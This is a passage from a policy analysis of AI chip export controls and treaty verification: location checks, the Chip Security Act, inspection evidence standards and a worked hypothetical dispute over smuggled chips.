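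### Location checks in US law and Nvidia's products

A register would be more reliable if chips could report their location. *Tracking AI Chips*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes location verification as a key proposal for enforcing US export controls.

The usual method of checking a chip's location measures how long the chip takes to answer a message. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. Shenzhen is roughly 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a message from a server in Singapore to a chip in Shenzhen and back takes at least 26 milliseconds. If the answer comes back in 3 milliseconds, the chip that sent it isn't in Shenzhen. A slow answer proves much less, because the network may be busy or the owner may have added a delay. If no answer comes, the chip may only have been switched off.

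Scher and Thiergart warn that someone who extracted the secret key a chip uses to sign its answers to location checks could have a machine in Johor answer for a chip in Shenzhen. They think today's chips probably couldn't withstand such an attack by a capable state. Location checks would therefore be better evidence against a trader than against a government.

No US law requires these checks yet. Eight members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act on 15 May 2025, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). The version that a House committee passed in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that location messages are only one option, since periodic audits at the customer's site would also satisfy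 the bill. Rehman, a blogger who disclaims legal expertise, objects that "periodic" doesn't mean unannounced. The dummy servers allegedly prepared the day before an inspection suggest that this flaw is serious.

In November 2026 senators were considering adding the bill and two others on chip security to the annual defence bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 3 December the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to add three chip-export bills. They probably include the Chip Security Act, but Congress had not released the text by 4 December.

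Nvidia already sells part of the technology. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across several data centres and could show which country they are in. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) relays an interview in which Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsors the bill, said Nvidia's staff had told him the company could build the required safeguards. The staff put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm his account. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, has called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

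A monitoring tool designed to serve the customer is of little use against a customer who wants to hide chips. Even if the law required such monitoring, it would mostly affect future exports, so chips that smugglers took to China in 2024 and 2025 would remain unmonitored.

### A ladder of standards

Baker and colleagues list what inspectors could do about an ambiguous finding, starting with a request for clarification. They could then investigate one site or company closely, ask for more intrusive access, demand a temporary shutdown, or impose a partial penalty. A treaty could attach a standard of evidence to the main steps:

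| Step | Evidence needed | What the accused state must do |
|---|---|---|
| Request to explain | One specific discrepancy, such as delivered chips missing from the register | Answer with documents |
| Inspection | A discrepancy that remains after the answer, and an independent source that points to a site | Open the site |
| Finding of breach | Evidence that the state has seen and could answer, and that leaves no reasonable innocent explanation | Correct the declaration and accept penalties |

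The standard rises with the severity of the response because mistakes do more harm. In the earlier example of 1,000 states, 78 had a suspicious gap in their chip accounts, and 38 of them were honest. Sending all 78 a letter would do the honest ones little harm, but sanctioning them all would punish 38 innocent states and give others less reason to comply.

The standard of proof for finding a breach could also vary with the gravity of the charge, as it does at the ICJ. Baker and colleagues mention 90% confidence as a level inspectors might accept. States are more likely to agree on a number before any of them is accused.

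### How the dispute with State B could end

Suppose State B has joined a treaty with all these rules and has no seat on its council. State A has traced 120,000 smuggled H100-equivalents to B, and B's chip accounts show a gap of 170,000, give or take 56,000. State A sends the chips' serial numbers to the technical body, which finds none of them in B's register. This discrepancy is specific enough to justify asking B to explain it.

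B may have a good answer. It says that 70,000 of the H100-equivalents are in its register, but listed under server numbers instead of chip numbers. They also passed through its customs, so State A counted them twice. Another 30,000 arrived after the last 90-day update. The remaining 20,000 went on to State C, which confirms receiving them.

These answers reduce the gap from 170,000 to 50,000, which is less than the measurement error. The inspectors then choose 300 of the chips that B says it still has and read their electronic serial numbers. If even 1% of those chips were missing, the sample would have a 95% chance of including at least one missing chip. The inspectors find all 300, and the case closes. B did not give the required notice before it moved chips to State C, and the technical body can record this violation without accusing B of hiding anything.

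The dispute escalates if B says the chips never arrived. The delivery records and an informant both point to the same three buildings, which is enough for an inspection. B opens the buildings within 24 hours, and the inspectors find ordinary office computers.

A visit that finds no chips helps B more if the inspectors were likely to find any that B had put there. After seeing the gap, the analyst thought there was a 51% chance that B was hiding chips. If the visit had a 90% chance of exposing a cheat, finding nothing lowers that probability to about 9%. If B had enough warning to cut the chance of exposure to 50%, the probability falls only to 34%. Watching the buildings during the 24-hour wait therefore makes the result more valuable to B as well as to State A.

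The technical body shouldn't find a breach on this evidence. B has opened every building that State A could name, and demanding more would require B to prove that something doesn't exist, as Iraq had to. The presumption that B holds the chips should lapse unless new evidence appears. Because 120,000 H100-equivalents are still missing, the investigators should retrace the procurement trail. The freight company may have delivered the chips to another country and falsified the receipts.

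Finally, B might refuse to let anyone in. Its letter of refusal would immediately prove one breach, because the treaty requires access. Under the presumption, the technical body could also add the 120,000 traced H100-equivalents to B's declared 1.15 million. If the treaty capped B at 1.2 million, that total would put B over the limit.

The refusal wouldn't prove that B held the other 50,000 in the gap or had trained a forbidden model, because B might have a legitimate secret to protect, such as a military computer in the next room. But B could cover the screens and let inspectors read only the serial numbers. If it refused to do that too, the innocent explanation would be much harder to believe. Under the draft agreement, the council could then order more monitoring, make B give up hardware, or call for sanctions.

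### Where the rules could fail

Foreign records don't cover domestic chips, so the draft agreement would have monitors track chips from the factory, including memory production and final packaging, and would halt production at any plant they couldn't monitor. A factory could still cheat by exaggerating how many chips fail testing. If it made 500,000 chips and reported a 40% failure rate when the true rate was 30%, 50,000 working chips would be missing from the records. The rule that broken chips stay in the records until someone witnesses their destruction would help prevent this if it applied from the moment a chip left the production line. Manufacturers would dislike this because they closely guard their failure rates as commercial secrets.

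A state can also falsify its own customs database, so inspectors should give an entry that favours the state little weight unless a foreign seller or carrier has a matching record. Two friendly governments could still agree to falsify both countries' records of a sale, but they would then have to explain where the chips bearing the manufacturer's serial numbers had gone.

Presumptions may penalize states for poor bookkeeping. If companies in State B had lost track of only 2% of the state's declared chips, B would be unable to account for 23,000 H100-equivalents. A treaty could reduce this problem by letting states correct their first register without penalty, and by applying the strictest presumptions only to chips sold after it took effect. It could also allow gaps below an agreed size. But a state could then hide up to that many chips every year, so the limit should apply to the running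 total of missing chips.

The hardest objection to answer is that these rules favour the countries where the suppliers are based. American officials can already obtain Nvidia's files, and could choose which discrepancies to pursue. To stop any one government from choosing the targets, the treaty could require Nvidia, Huawei and every other supplier to report directly to the technical body, which would check all members, including the United States, on the same schedule. But under the draft agreement, the United States and China would still receive all the data and could each veto an inspection, so they could keep their own data centres closed while smaller states had to open theirs.
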